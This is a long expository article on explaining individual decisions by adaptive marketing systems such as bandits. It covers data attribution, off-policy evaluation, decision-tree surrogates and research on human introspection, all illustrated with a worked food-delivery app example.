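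Koh and Liang checked the method on a simple model that recognizes handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 images. For the 500 images with the most predicted influence on one misread digit, the predictions closely matched the results of retraining the model. They also found that a correctly labelled 7 could lower the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because the two images were so different as inputs to the model. A search for the most similar past cases would have missed this effect.

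*Gradient tracing*, best known from the TracIn method, follows the training run instead. For each update that used the observation, the analyst multiplies the step size by the product of two gradients to estimate how far the update moved the output in question. The analyst then adds up these estimates to get the observation's score. This avoids H but requires copies of the model from different points in training.

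All these estimates are less reliable for neural networks. Influence functions assume that training has found the single best set of parameters, which it rarely does for a network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed on many tasks that influence functions failed to predict the effect of retraining and closely matched a different quantity.

Retraining is also an unreliable standard, because its result depends partly on chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that in an experiment with a small network, outputs varied so much between runs that predicted and actual leave-one-out effects were almost uncorrelated. The effects were real but appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs. An average over possible runs does not explain the particular model that chose a customer's message. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore holds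 the randomness of training fixed and estimates how that one model would have differed with other data.

A high influence score can also be misleading about what the model learned from an observation. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, to check which sentences had taught it. The sentences that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

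### When the system gathers its own data

Each of these methods assumes that deleting one observation leaves the others unchanged, which is false for a system that gathers its own data. If the food-delivery app had not recorded an early order that followed the new restaurant message, it would have sent that message less often and missed some of the responses it later learned from.

The deletion can therefore mean two things, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes. In *replay*, the altered system learns from the same later data that the original collected. In *recollection*, it makes its own choices and learns from whatever follows.

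A bandit problem with two arms shows how far apart the answers can be. Arm A always pays and arm B pays 90% of the time. The system starts with a 25% probability of choosing A. After a reward, it raises the log-odds of the arm it chose by a step size divided by that arm's probability, so a success on a rarely chosen arm counts for more. A round without a reward changes nothing. In the first round, with a step size of about 0.27, the system chooses A, gets the reward and moves to 50%. The second round has a step size of 1.5 and can go three ways:

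| Second round | Chance, with first reward | Final probability of A, with first reward | Chance, without first reward | Final probability of A, without first reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 50% | 95.3% | 25% | 99.3% |
| B pays | 45% | 4.7% | 67.5% | 4.3% |
| B does not pay | 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 25% |

The original system ends with an average probability of 52.3% for A, the better arm. Replay combines the original chances of 50%, 45% and 5% with the altered system's final probabilities, which gives 52.8%. By that measure, the first reward did slight harm. Recollection takes both the chances and the final probabilities from the altered system, which gives 29.6%, so by this measure the first reward helped a great deal.

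Replay goes wrong here because of the top row. A system that never learned from the first reward still chooses A 25% of the time, so a success on A in the second round counts double and raises A's probability to 99.3%. Replay gives the system that success half the time, although the system would choose A only 25% of the time on its own.

Rege proves that the signs can differ when the first reward gets slightly less weight, whereas the figures above come from removing its effect entirely. The paper's informal explanation of the reversal starts from a reward of zero, which would not change this system at all, but the proof uses a success.

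### What the logs can and cannot settle

More information about replays does not always solve the problem. Rege imagines an analyst who knows the probability of every possible sequence of later data and how the altered system would end up after each one. Even this analyst may be unable to work out the recollection answer.

The proof uses a family of environments in which the second round produces a 0 or a 1, and that number is the final result. When the first observation's weight changes by ε, the probability of a 1 becomes 1/(1 + e^(−γε)), where γ measures how strongly the environment reacts to a changed system. If the weight is unchanged, the probability is one half for every γ, so all the environments produce the same records and the same replays. But the observation's effect under recollection is γ/4, which can be any number.

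Logged data are enough when the system affects later data only through its actions. The company must also know how the system updates itself and what probability it gave each action. The original system must have had some chance of doing anything the altered system might later do, and the company must be able to use the logs to calculate the quantity it wants to explain.

The analyst can then reweight the existing records instead of collecting new data. In the two-armed case, the altered system chooses A 25% of the time instead of 50%, so each record with A gets a weight of 0.5. It chooses B 75% of the time instead of 50%, so each record with B gets a weight of 1.5. With these weights, the altered system's final probabilities average 29.6%, which is the recollection answer.

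The food-delivery app might meet these conditions if it recorded its propensities. It would fail them if marketers read the system's estimates and withdrew the messages that looked weak, because an altered system might have led them to withdraw different ones. In practice, the app also has only one history, while the theorem treats the probabilities of different futures as known. Multiplying the ratios over thousands of decisions produces very uneven weights, which make the estimate too noisy to use.

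Replay comes close to recollection if the system learns in small steps and never becomes nearly certain of an action. Rege gives an upper limit on the gap between the two, which falls to a quarter when the step size is halved. With steps of constant size, this limit grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so it offers little reassurance about a system that has been learning for a year.

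### How well tracing works in practice

Researchers have tested data attribution for such systems mostly on games and simulated robots. Many of these tests use *proximal policy optimization*, a method that trains in rounds. Each round collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then updates the policy on that batch. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied gradient tracing to each round separately, because the batch stays fixed within a round. The most harmful records tended to be those in which the program had misjudged how good an action was. Discarding harmful records in every round reduced the number of rounds needed to reach the same performance by 20% to 67%.

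Hu and colleagues also followed how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had seemed to work or another action had seemed to fail, whatever the situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one in question. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and were largely noise. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, mainly because the scores don't account for each record's effect on later data.

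A record that looks harmful in its own round can turn out to be useful later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found such cases in a simulated moon lander and built a method that follows a record's effect through later rounds. It can include or leave out the effect of collecting different data. To test it on two simulated walking robots, they removed groups of records, retrained with newly collected data and compared the results with the predictions:

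| Method | Rank correlation, first robot | Rank correlation, second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing (TracIn) | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Later updates and different data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Accounting for different data made almost no difference, which is encouraging for replay. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, which gives a changed policy little time to affect later learning, and Liu and colleagues caution that the result may not hold everywhere. Using the scores to discard harmful records reduced the experience needed for the same performance by 42.8% on average. The scores can therefore separate useful from harmful data in bulk, but correlations of about 0.2 are too weak to support a claim about what led to a single decision.

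Exact answers are possible for a system that stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a simulated car this way and logged every update. They then replayed the log without the car's "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or getting too close to an obstacle. On the full driving task, the original car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. Without the bad experiences it reached the goal from none, and the same happened when they kept the experiences but removed the penalties. (The bad experiences made up 22% of the updates. Irfan and colleagues did not try removing as many ordinary ones, so the sheer amount of missing data may account for part of the effect.)

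They also looked at 47 decisions that one of the altered cars had got wrong shortly before failing. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or just their penalties, made the original car choose the same wrong action. The median group contained one experience. In one case, the original car braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead, which had taken it off the road in the same situation in training episode 435. The table favoured braking by 6.14 points with that record and going straight by 1.49 without it. Removing only the penalty reduced braking's lead to 0.48 points, so most of the effect came from the penalty.

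This traces a decision to a single event, but the conditions were favourable because many of the car's choices were near ties, which one record can easily tip. Irfan and colleagues also note that replaying a fixed log does not show how the car would have explored if it had trained without the record.

The same kind of search works for the food-delivery app's comparison of two groups. In the lapsed customer's draw, the new restaurant beat the discount by 0.6 points. Deleting four of the 91 customers who ordered would lower the new restaurant's estimate by 0.5 points. Deleting five would lower it by 0.63, and with the same random noise she would have got the discount. Her message therefore depended on those orders, but no particular five customers were the reason for it, because any five would do and there are more than 46 million ways to choose them.

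### How much comes from other customers

Aampe tells clients that each user gets an agent that "learns exclusively from their behavior". If so, a decision about one customer should trace back only to her own data. The company also says this protects against bias, because its agents learn from individuals instead of aggregating across groups.

Other people's data enter the system in two ways, according to the company's own paper, by Abboud and colleagues. Similar users serve as the comparison group for measuring each message's effect, and their data provide the starting estimate, or *prior*, for any option the user has not yet tried.

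A separate small calculation shows how long a borrowed belief can last. Suppose similar users supply a prior of 6 successes and 94 failures. The customer then gets five messages and responds to one of them, so the system's estimate of her response rate is

(6 + 1) / (100 + 5) = 7/105 = 6.7%.

Her own response rate is 20%, but her five messages get only 5/105, or 4.8%, of the weight. At two such messages a week, her data would take almost a year to reach half the weight. Abboud and colleagues do not give the strength of their prior, and a weaker one would lose influence faster. If it were worth 10 messages instead of 100, her five messages would already have a third of the weight.

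The borrowed 95% largely determines how the system treats the customer, but hardly any of it comes from any one person. Suppose the prior summarizes 2,000 similar users with five messages each, scaled down to the weight of 100 messages. Deleting one of their 600 successes would lower the customer's estimate by about 0.009 points, while deleting her own success would lower it by 0.9 points. But if the whole group had responded 2% of the time instead of 6%, her estimate would be 2.9% instead of 6.7%.

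Aampe's statement may be accurate about the period after the start, if each agent updates its beliefs only on its own user's responses. But it is not accurate about the prior, which matters most for new users and untried options. This also weakens the argument about bias, because a new user whom the system matches with the wrong people starts with those people's average and may keep something close to it for months.

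### What "it learned this from customers like you" can mean

For the customer with five messages, this sentence would describe her estimate fairly, since about 95% of it came from similar users. It can also be useful, because an engineer can test it by swapping in another group's data and seeing how far the estimate moves. "Like you" would mean similar by the system's own measure, which may have nothing to do with the traits she has in mind.

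This does not mean that the company can identify the people responsible, or that it knows how the system would treat the customer today if those people had responded differently. Different responses would have led the system to send different messages and learn from those, which replaying the old data leaves out.

The sentence would be misleading for the lapsed customer. The app had learned from lapsed customers and coupon users to favour the discount, but the discount lost the draw. The app's estimate for the new restaurant comes from customers in general.

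## Describe the pattern the decision belongs to

Nobody can tell from one message whether the lapsed customer really had a 31% chance of getting the message about the new restaurant, because she could have received it under almost any odds. To check the odds, an analyst has to look at the records of many customers like her. The analyst can use the same records to see how the policy treats different groups and whether another policy would bring in more orders.

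### Count who gets what

The easiest method is to count messages by customer group. Among 10,000 lapsed coupon users, the app should send the new restaurant to about 3,085. The count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.3085 × 0.6915), or about 46, so anything from 2,993 to 3,177 would be unremarkable. If staff had replaced 10% of messages with the new restaurant without recording it, the expected count would be 3,777, which is 15 standard deviations above the expected 3,085. With only 100 customers, the same overrides would raise the expected count from 31 to 38, and the standard deviation would be almost 5, so the analyst could easily miss them.

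In a real system, customers have different propensities, which change whenever the policy is retrained. The analyst can add up the logged propensities, p, to get the expected count, and take the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) to get its standard deviation. For 10,000 customers in the app's usual mix, the expected count is 5,574 new-restaurant messages, with a standard deviation of 48.

A matching count confirms only that the app followed its own odds, and the estimates behind those odds could still be badly wrong. The calculation also assumes a separate draw for each customer. If the app made one draw every morning and applied it to everyone, all 10,000 lapsed coupon users could get the same message that day.

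These rates can shift because the policy changed or because the mix of customers did. If the share of lapsed customers at the food-delivery app rose from 40% to 60%, the share of discounts would rise from 44% to 48%, even if each group's odds stayed the same. A difference in mix could also give two age groups different discount rates, even if the policy never used age. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), which describes a system that arranges the modules on a shop's web pages, charts how often each option ranked first during the experiment. It attributes the shifts to the system adapting to context, but a change in the mix of visitors can also shift such rates. Comparing customers with the same recorded features separates the two explanations.

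### Estimate what another policy would have earned

Counts show what the policy does, but a marketer also wants to know whether another policy would work better. A live test would answer that, but it would expose real customers to a possibly worse policy. Off-policy evaluation uses existing records instead. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík et al., 2014) defines the *value* of a policy as the average reward it would earn. Estimating a new policy's value is difficult because each record contains the outcome of only one message, which may not be the one the new policy would have sent.

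The *inverse-propensity* estimate deals with this by giving each record a weight:

value of new policy ≈ (1/n) × Σ [ q(a|x) / p(a|x) ] × r

Here n is the number of records, x the customer's features, a the message she got and r the reward. The logged propensity is p(a|x), and q(a|x) is the probability that the new policy would send the same message.

Suppose we evaluate a policy of always sending the new-restaurant message. A lapsed coupon user who got that message has a weight of 1/0.31, or about 3.2, and one who got the discount has a weight of zero. Out of 100 such customers, about 31 got the new-restaurant message, and if 13% of those ordered, that makes about four orders. Counting each order 3.2 times gives an estimate of about 13 orders if all 100 had got the message.

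The method fails if the old policy never sent a message that the new one would send, because weighting can't make up for missing records. It becomes unreliable if the old policy rarely sent the message. If the app had given the new restaurant a 1% chance for some customers, each of their orders would count 100 times. A single order among 10,000 records would raise the estimate by one percentage point.

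An analyst can avoid the weights by fitting a model that predicts the reward of each message and averaging its predictions. Dudík and colleagues call this the *direct method*. It is steadier, but any error in the model goes straight into the answer. Their preferred *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

value of new policy ≈ (1/n) × Σ { m(x) + [ q(a|x) / p(a|x) ] × [ r − m(x, a) ] }

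In this formula, m(x, a) is the predicted reward for the message the customer got, and m(x) is the prediction for the message the new policy would send. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are accurate. It also usually varies less than the inverse-propensity estimate, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors.

The doubly robust method would help the food-delivery app very little. Suppose 8% of customers order without any message, as in the comparison behind the new restaurant's estimate. With 10,000 records, the estimated value of "always new restaurant" then has a standard error of 0.48 points by the inverse propensity method and 0.47 by the doubly robust method. Nearly all the noise comes from whether a particular customer happens to order, which no model of her features can predict.

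An estimate with a narrow margin of error can still be wrong. Lee and colleagues compared the methods on real click logs from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. They knew the policy's true click rate was 0.420%. The direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which misses the true rate. The intervals from inverse-propensity methods were about 20 times as wide and included it. The direct method's interval accounted for noise in the data but not for error in the model.

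### What the food-delivery policy earns

The app's own estimates are enough to compare four policies. The table shows the average lift for each group, in percentage points:

| Policy | Both traits (12%) | One trait (46%) | Neither trait (42%) | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 5.69 | 5 | 4.69 | 4.95 |
| Always new restaurant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Always discount | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.70 |
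| Always the best estimate | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.12 |

By these estimates, the app would currently do slightly better if it ignored its customer data and sent everyone the new restaurant. Personalization can add 0.12 points (from 5.00 to 5.12), but exploration subtracts 0.17 (from 5.12 to 4.95).

The current policy does worse overall than "always new restaurant", although it does better for customers like the lapsed customer, with 5.69 points against 5. The loss comes from the much larger group with neither trait, who get the discount 31% of the time even though it is a point worse for them. If the app sent the discount to fewer than about 20% of that group, its policy would beat "always new restaurant".

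The table leaves out the value of what the app learns by exploring. Across all customers, knowing for certain which message was better would add about 0.58 points to the best-estimate policy. Exploration will recover only part of that, but that part could easily exceed 0.17 points.

The table uses the direct method, so the ranking also depends on the estimates. The new restaurant's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If its true lift were 4 instead of 5, "always discount" would rank first with 4.70, ahead of the current policy with 4.40 and "always new restaurant" with 4.00. Checking the 0.05-point gap between the current policy and "always new restaurant" by inverse propensity would take about 2.2 million messages, and even then the gap would be only twice its standard error.

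In Thumbtack's push-notification data, Lee and colleagues found that a personalized policy was the only one to beat random choice, but it had almost no advantage over the best single message. They think it may have done well because it avoided the risk of sending everyone the same message when nobody could tell which was best. They tested this on simulated customers whose features did not affect their responses. The personalized policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, entirely because it sent the better messages more often. In 31% of the simulations, the message that looked best in the training data was not the best one later. A company that compares its policy only with random choice can therefore mistake protection against picking the wrong message for successful personalization.

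Thumbtack's later live test produced no overall improvement. In one segment, where the messages differed in effectiveness, the policy did 43% better than random assignment, although Lee and colleagues call that finding exploratory. Most conversions came from another segment, where all five messages worked about equally well, so better personalization could not have helped there, though better messages might have.

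*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) found a similar result in medicine. It estimated that two personalized treatment policies would raise the rate of the desired outcome from 22.1% to 45.8% and 40.9%, but giving every patient the same treatment did about as well as either.

### Value gain, and whether marketers understand it

Off-policy evaluation can also show how much each part of a system contributes. *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits* (Maher, Gobbo and colleagues, 2024) defines the *value gain* of a message or customer feature as the value of the current policy minus the estimated value of the same policy without it. In the paper's example, a mobile game chooses which offer to show each player. The $0.99 offer has a value gain of 17 cents, meaning the game earns an estimated 17 cents more per player because it can show that offer.

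For the food-delivery app, removing the new restaurant message would leave "always discount", so the new restaurant message's value gain is 4.95 − 4.70 = 0.25 points. Removing the discount would leave "always new restaurant", so the discount's value gain is −0.05 points. A marketer who saw the negative number might delete the discount, even though it is the best message for 12% of customers. The discount adds 0.08 points through customers with both traits and loses 0.13 through customers with neither, so the app could keep it but send it less often to customers with neither trait.

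A feature's value gain depends on what the policy would do without it. If the app retrained its formula without the "lapsed" label and explored as much as before, its policy would be worth about 4.91 points, so the label's value gain is 0.04. Coupon use has about the same value gain.

Maher and colleagues at the London company Metica built a dashboard around this measure and tested it on three marketing professionals. All three had long experience with A/B tests, in which a company compares fixed versions on random groups, but little with bandit systems. Each explored the dashboard for 45 minutes and answered questions about it. They all understood the main figure, the percentage improvement over the original offer, and concluded from it that the system was worth keeping. They could also identify the weaker offers.

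A column called "expected benefit" showed the value gain of each offer, but none of the three could say what the gain was measured against, even with extensive prompting. They first guessed the original offer, then realized this was impossible because the original offer had its own value in the column. All three also asked whether the results were statistically significant, which the dashboard did not show. Two used a chart of value gains to discuss which customer features to remove, while the third relied on personal experience of users in different countries.

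Maher and colleagues conclude that non-experts can manage such systems if the presentation is clear, and they blame the column's name for the confusion. They are also encouraged that nobody objected to the unfamiliar statistics. But three people are too few to establish much, and trusting a number without knowing what it measures is itself a risk. A name such as "orders we would lose without this message" might work better, though they did not test one.

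A more recent dashboard, TS-Insight, is meant for developers and researchers instead. According to *Autodiscover* (2026), it shows them the individual steps of Thompson sampling so that they can check the code, explain a particular choice or notice that the system has stopped trying an option.

### Imitate the policy with a decision tree

Value estimates show how well a policy works, but not which customers get which message. When there are too many features for a table of groups, an analyst can fit a surrogate model, such as a decision tree. The tree predicts what the policy will do from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the customer. Decision trees accounted for half of the 34 surrogate methods that Saulières found for explaining whole policies.

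*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that fits such a tree in rounds. VIPER first records what the original policy does in each situation and fits a tree to these records. Then it lets the tree make the decisions and records what the original policy would have done in the situations that result. It adds these cases to the data, fits a new tree and repeats, keeping the tree that performs best. The later rounds matter because a small mistake by the tree can lead to situations that the original policy never reached.

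VIPER also gives more weight to situations where the choice matters, measured by the difference in value between the best and worst action. Bastani and colleagues show why with a corridor, where the original policy walks left and, at one point, turns down to collect a large reward. Counting matching decisions would favour a student that always goes left, because it copies every step except that turn, but that student earns nothing. A student that always goes right copies almost none of the steps but reaches a different reward that is nearly as large.

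With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes (questions and endpoints) played the video game Pong perfectly, while a method that counted all mistakes equally needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, and the tree still did slightly worse than the original network. An analyst could trace any one decision through that tree, but as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, people can't work through very deep trees themselves.

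The weighting is less suitable for explaining who gets what. In the food-delivery example, both messages have the same estimate for customers with exactly one trait, so these customers would have zero weight. They make up 46% of the total, and the tree could assign them either message without losing any value.

A tree that performs well in tests can still be wrong in some cases. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score in all 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used a program to check every possible start and found that the paddle could miss the ball when it began near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. They could find and repair it because the tree was small enough to check exhaustively, and making such checks possible is the main purpose of their method.

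When a system makes decisions in sequence, one small decision tree per stage may be easier to read than a single large tree. For studies that question people repeatedly, *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) turns a neural policy for choosing what to measure into one shallow tree per period, which researchers can follow by hand.

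### Use a simple policy from the start

A company can also let a simple tree make the decisions, so that the explanation is the policy itself. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, calculate a doubly robust score for how much each person would benefit from treatment. They then choose the shallow tree whose treatment assignments have the highest total score, rather than the tree that best imitates another model. Searching every possible tree guarantees finding the best one, but *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) notes that this takes more computation than choosing the tree's questions one at a time.

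Athey and Wager applied this to a trial of a Californian programme that helps welfare recipients find work. The data covered 19,170 people, some of whom had been randomly chosen to wait years for access. They set the cost of the programme close to its average benefit, so a policy could gain only by choosing the right people. A tree with two levels of questions gained an estimated $98 in quarterly income per person over random assignment, and an unrestricted model gained $95. The standard errors were $26, so the two gains are effectively equal. Athey and Wager used race and gender to estimate the effects accurately but kept both out of the tree.

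Trees with a single question gained only $65 and were unstable. When Athey and Wager left out a different tenth of the data each time, six of the ten trees assigned the programme to high-school graduates and four to people with children. The same could happen with the food-delivery app. "Send the discount to coupon users" and "send the discount to lapsed customers" would both earn 5.12 points, although they treat 46% of customers differently. A slight change in the data could therefore change both the rule and the reason the company gives.

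Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured how much profit is lost by keeping a targeting rule simple. An electronics retailer had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Zhang looked for the most profitable targeting rule that a salesperson could state in one sentence. The resulting rule selects customers who bought a lot at Christmas but did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

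| Policy | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network | $3.03 |
| Three-condition rule, learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Two-level policy tree | $2.72 |
| Three-condition rule, imitating the network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The rule lowers profit by 23 cents per customer, or 7.5%, though the difference is not statistically significant. Zhang recommends learning the rule directly from the data, because imitating the network also copies its mistakes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of learning directly, because the directly learned rule used 80% of the data, while the imitation split that 80% between training the network and fitting the rule.

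A system that explores still acts partly at random, even if its models are simple trees. *A Practical Method for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems Using Decision Trees* (Elmachtoub, McNellis and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to imitate Thompson sampling with trees. Before every decision, the system fits a new tree for each message to a random resample of past data, then sends the message whose tree predicts the best result. Anyone could read the trees used to choose a particular message, but an identical customer a minute later might get a different one because the trees had changed.

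### A tree that is right about 95% of decisions

A surrogate can agree with the original system on most customers and still do badly on the cases people ask about. Zhang's three-condition rule and the neural network agree on 75.9% of customers, but each selects only about 18%, so two policies that chose that many at random would agree on about 70%. The rule selects only about a third of the customers to whom the network would send a coupon.

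Suppose the food-delivery app stopped exploring and always sent the message with the best estimate, choosing the new restaurant in a tie. Only lapsed coupon users would get the discount. A tree with no questions, which predicts the new restaurant for everyone, would be correct for 88% of customers. If lapsed coupon users made up 5% of customers instead of 12%, the tree would be correct for 95% of customers but still wrong for every lapsed coupon user.

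Those customers are also the most likely to ask, because they got something unusual. If they were ten times as likely to ask as everyone else, the tree would be wrong for about a third of the people who asked.

With exploration, no tree could come close to matching 95% of the messages. Even the best possible guess from a customer's traits would match only 60% of the messages the current policy sends, because random draws decide the rest. A tree that predicts probabilities instead can reproduce this app's odds exactly with two levels of questions, about lapsing and coupon use. It gives the lapsed customer a 69% chance of getting the discount.

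With more features, a short tree has to average over customers whom the policy treats differently. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026) gives an example from a model that selects people for a weight-related health intervention. A simple rule, based on a score for family history of diabetes, picks out 80 people with an average predicted benefit of 25 percentage points. The full model selects only some of them, so the rule can't explain why a particular person was left out.

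One alternative is to fit a separate simple model around each person. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) did this for cancer treatment and reports that, for two patients, the local models accounted for 96% and 97% of the variation in the complex model's nearby predictions. But each patient gets a different rule, and no single rule describes the policy as a whole.

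## Choose between explaining one decision and explaining the pattern

The general pattern may not hold for the customer who asks, but tracing the decision about her takes work and may not show the company anything to change. Schaun Wheeler, who co-wrote the Aampe papers, thinks this tracing is mostly a waste of effort. In *Why Auditing a Single Agent Decision Misses the Point* (2025), he answers clients who ask how to audit one decision by an "agent", Aampe's name for the software that chooses a user's messages.

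Wheeler argues that people asked why they did something almost always give a reason, and that it is almost certainly at least partly wrong, because habits and hunches they don't notice drive much of their behavior. Wheeler thinks agents are more like people in this way than like ordinary software. A company could technically trace every event and update that shaped an agent, but the system samples, combines and transforms the data so often that nobody can clearly work out what produced a particular message. Even a successful trace often yields "a just-so story, not a lever you can pull". Wheeler would rather have clients ask why agents seldom mention some use case, or why they ignore a product category the client wants to promote. The answers lead to action, such as adding messages, changing priorities or stating the goal more clearly.

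Aampe has an interest in this conclusion because audits of single decisions take up its staff's time and can reveal embarrassing messages, while averages show its product at its best. Parts of its argument are still right, and the rest could be too.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Wheeler cites no research, but psychologists have argued about this for decades. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

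In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the share of answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students rarely mentioned the pairs when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what plausibly causes what, and are right only when the theory happens to fit.

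But some of the students who cited their mothers may have been right. If the word pairs never discouraged anyone from giving an answer, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and the experiment cannot show which ones. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right to think something else mattered more, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

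Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by knowing what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Some justified their choice by features that only the face they had not chosen had. Independent raters found these reasons as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then compared the wording of 228 reasons for real choices with 163 for swapped ones and found very few differences. So a listener can't reliably tell from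 how a reason sounds whether it is true.

Wheeler's "almost certainly" is still too strong. In 1978, Smith and Miller argued in reply to Nisbett and Wilson that the pair had used the wrong statistical tests and stated their claim in a form no evidence could refute, according to a summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from knowing how they made it.

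The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then estimated how much each attribute had influenced their choices. The correlation between these estimates and the weights that best fitted their actual choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Observers who saw the same choices, and earned more for accurate answers, were less accurate than the people who had made them. Individual participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance.

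None of this settles whether a company can explain its software, because the company doesn't have to rely on the software's own explanation. The participants in these experiments had no record of their thinking to consult, but the food-delivery app has a record showing that the discount drew 5.4 and the new restaurant 6.0. According to *Our Analytics*, Wheeler's company, Aampe, also saves the inputs and outputs of its agents' decisions for later analysis.

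The comparison with people works better when a company asks a language model to explain why it did something. Researchers at Anthropic point out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

An analyst who knows only that a lapsed customer got a message about a new restaurant will quickly think of a reason, perhaps that novelty tempts people back. This is the kind of plausible theory that Nisbett and Wilson describe, and it is false, because the customer's lapse made the message less likely.

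### The decision and the history behind it

Wheeler's point about tangled data applies to how an agent arrived at its estimates, not to what it did with them. The app's estimates of 6 and 5 and its two random draws determined the message, however the data had produced those estimates.

The history matters if someone asks why the estimates were 6 and 5. Wheeler's doubts are justified here, since many different sets of past orders could have changed the lapsed customer's result, and altering any of them would also have changed the data the app collected later. A company that can't answer this question can still answer the simpler one. Aampe's messages take more work to explain than the food-delivery app's because the system makes several draws and then looks for a matching message. But with seven sets of options, an analyst only has to check seven results and one match.

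Hightouch, a competitor, offers clients a screen called Inspector for part of this work. It shows when a user became eligible, which messages the system evaluated and sent, and when it skipped a send. Hightouch recommends Inspector for setup, quality checks and troubleshooting, and recommends a separate screen for trends across many users.

### What a single case can reveal

Wheeler is right that explaining the lapsed customer's case gives the marketer nothing to change. The discount lost a fair draw, so it would be a mistake to rewrite messages or change weights because of it. But nobody knows this before looking, and looking sometimes reveals a fault.

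Suppose the app fails to clear the "lapsed" label for 1% of its customers after they order again. Each of them becomes about 19 percentage points more likely to get a discount, which adds about 19 discounts per 10,000 messages. That increase is too small to notice in the total, which varies with a standard deviation of 48 from random draws alone. Comparing the total with the logged propensities would not reveal the fault even if it were far more common, because the app calculated those propensities from the wrong label. But anyone who opened one affected customer's record would see "lapsed" next to an order from last week.

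A broken frequency cap can be just as hard to see. If customers get an average of three messages a week, and the cap fails for one in 1,000, sending that customer 20, the average rises to only 3.02. An analyst could find the fault by checking the highest counts, but would have to think of doing so. A complaint from a customer who got 20 messages would reveal the fault without that check.

Other faults distort what the system learns. Braze's *Drive Real Value* describes messages that fail to go out without the decision software noticing, so that the software treats them as messages that did not work. In the food-delivery app, 13% of customers order after the new-restaurant message and 8% order without it. If a fifth of these messages never went out, the measured rate would fall to 12% and the estimated lift from 5 points to 4. The lapsed customer's chance of getting the message would then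 drop from 31% to 16%. In a weekly report, this would look like a message that had lost some of its appeal. Checking a few customers' delivery records could reveal the real cause. (Braze sells both delivery and decision software, and uses the problem as an argument for connecting the two.)

Answering even the questions Wheeler prefers may require examining individual decisions. Agents might ignore a product category because its estimates are low, because an eligibility rule excludes most users, or because nobody has written a message that fits. A count of messages looks the same for all three causes. Tracing 20 decisions would probably reveal the cause, and a count could then show how many customers it affects.

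### From the group to the member

The food-delivery app's message about a new restaurant has an average lift of 5 points, compared with 4.7 for the discount message. But in the same estimates, the discount works better for the lapsed customer, with a lift of 6 points compared with 5, so a marketer who knew only the averages would choose the wrong message for her.

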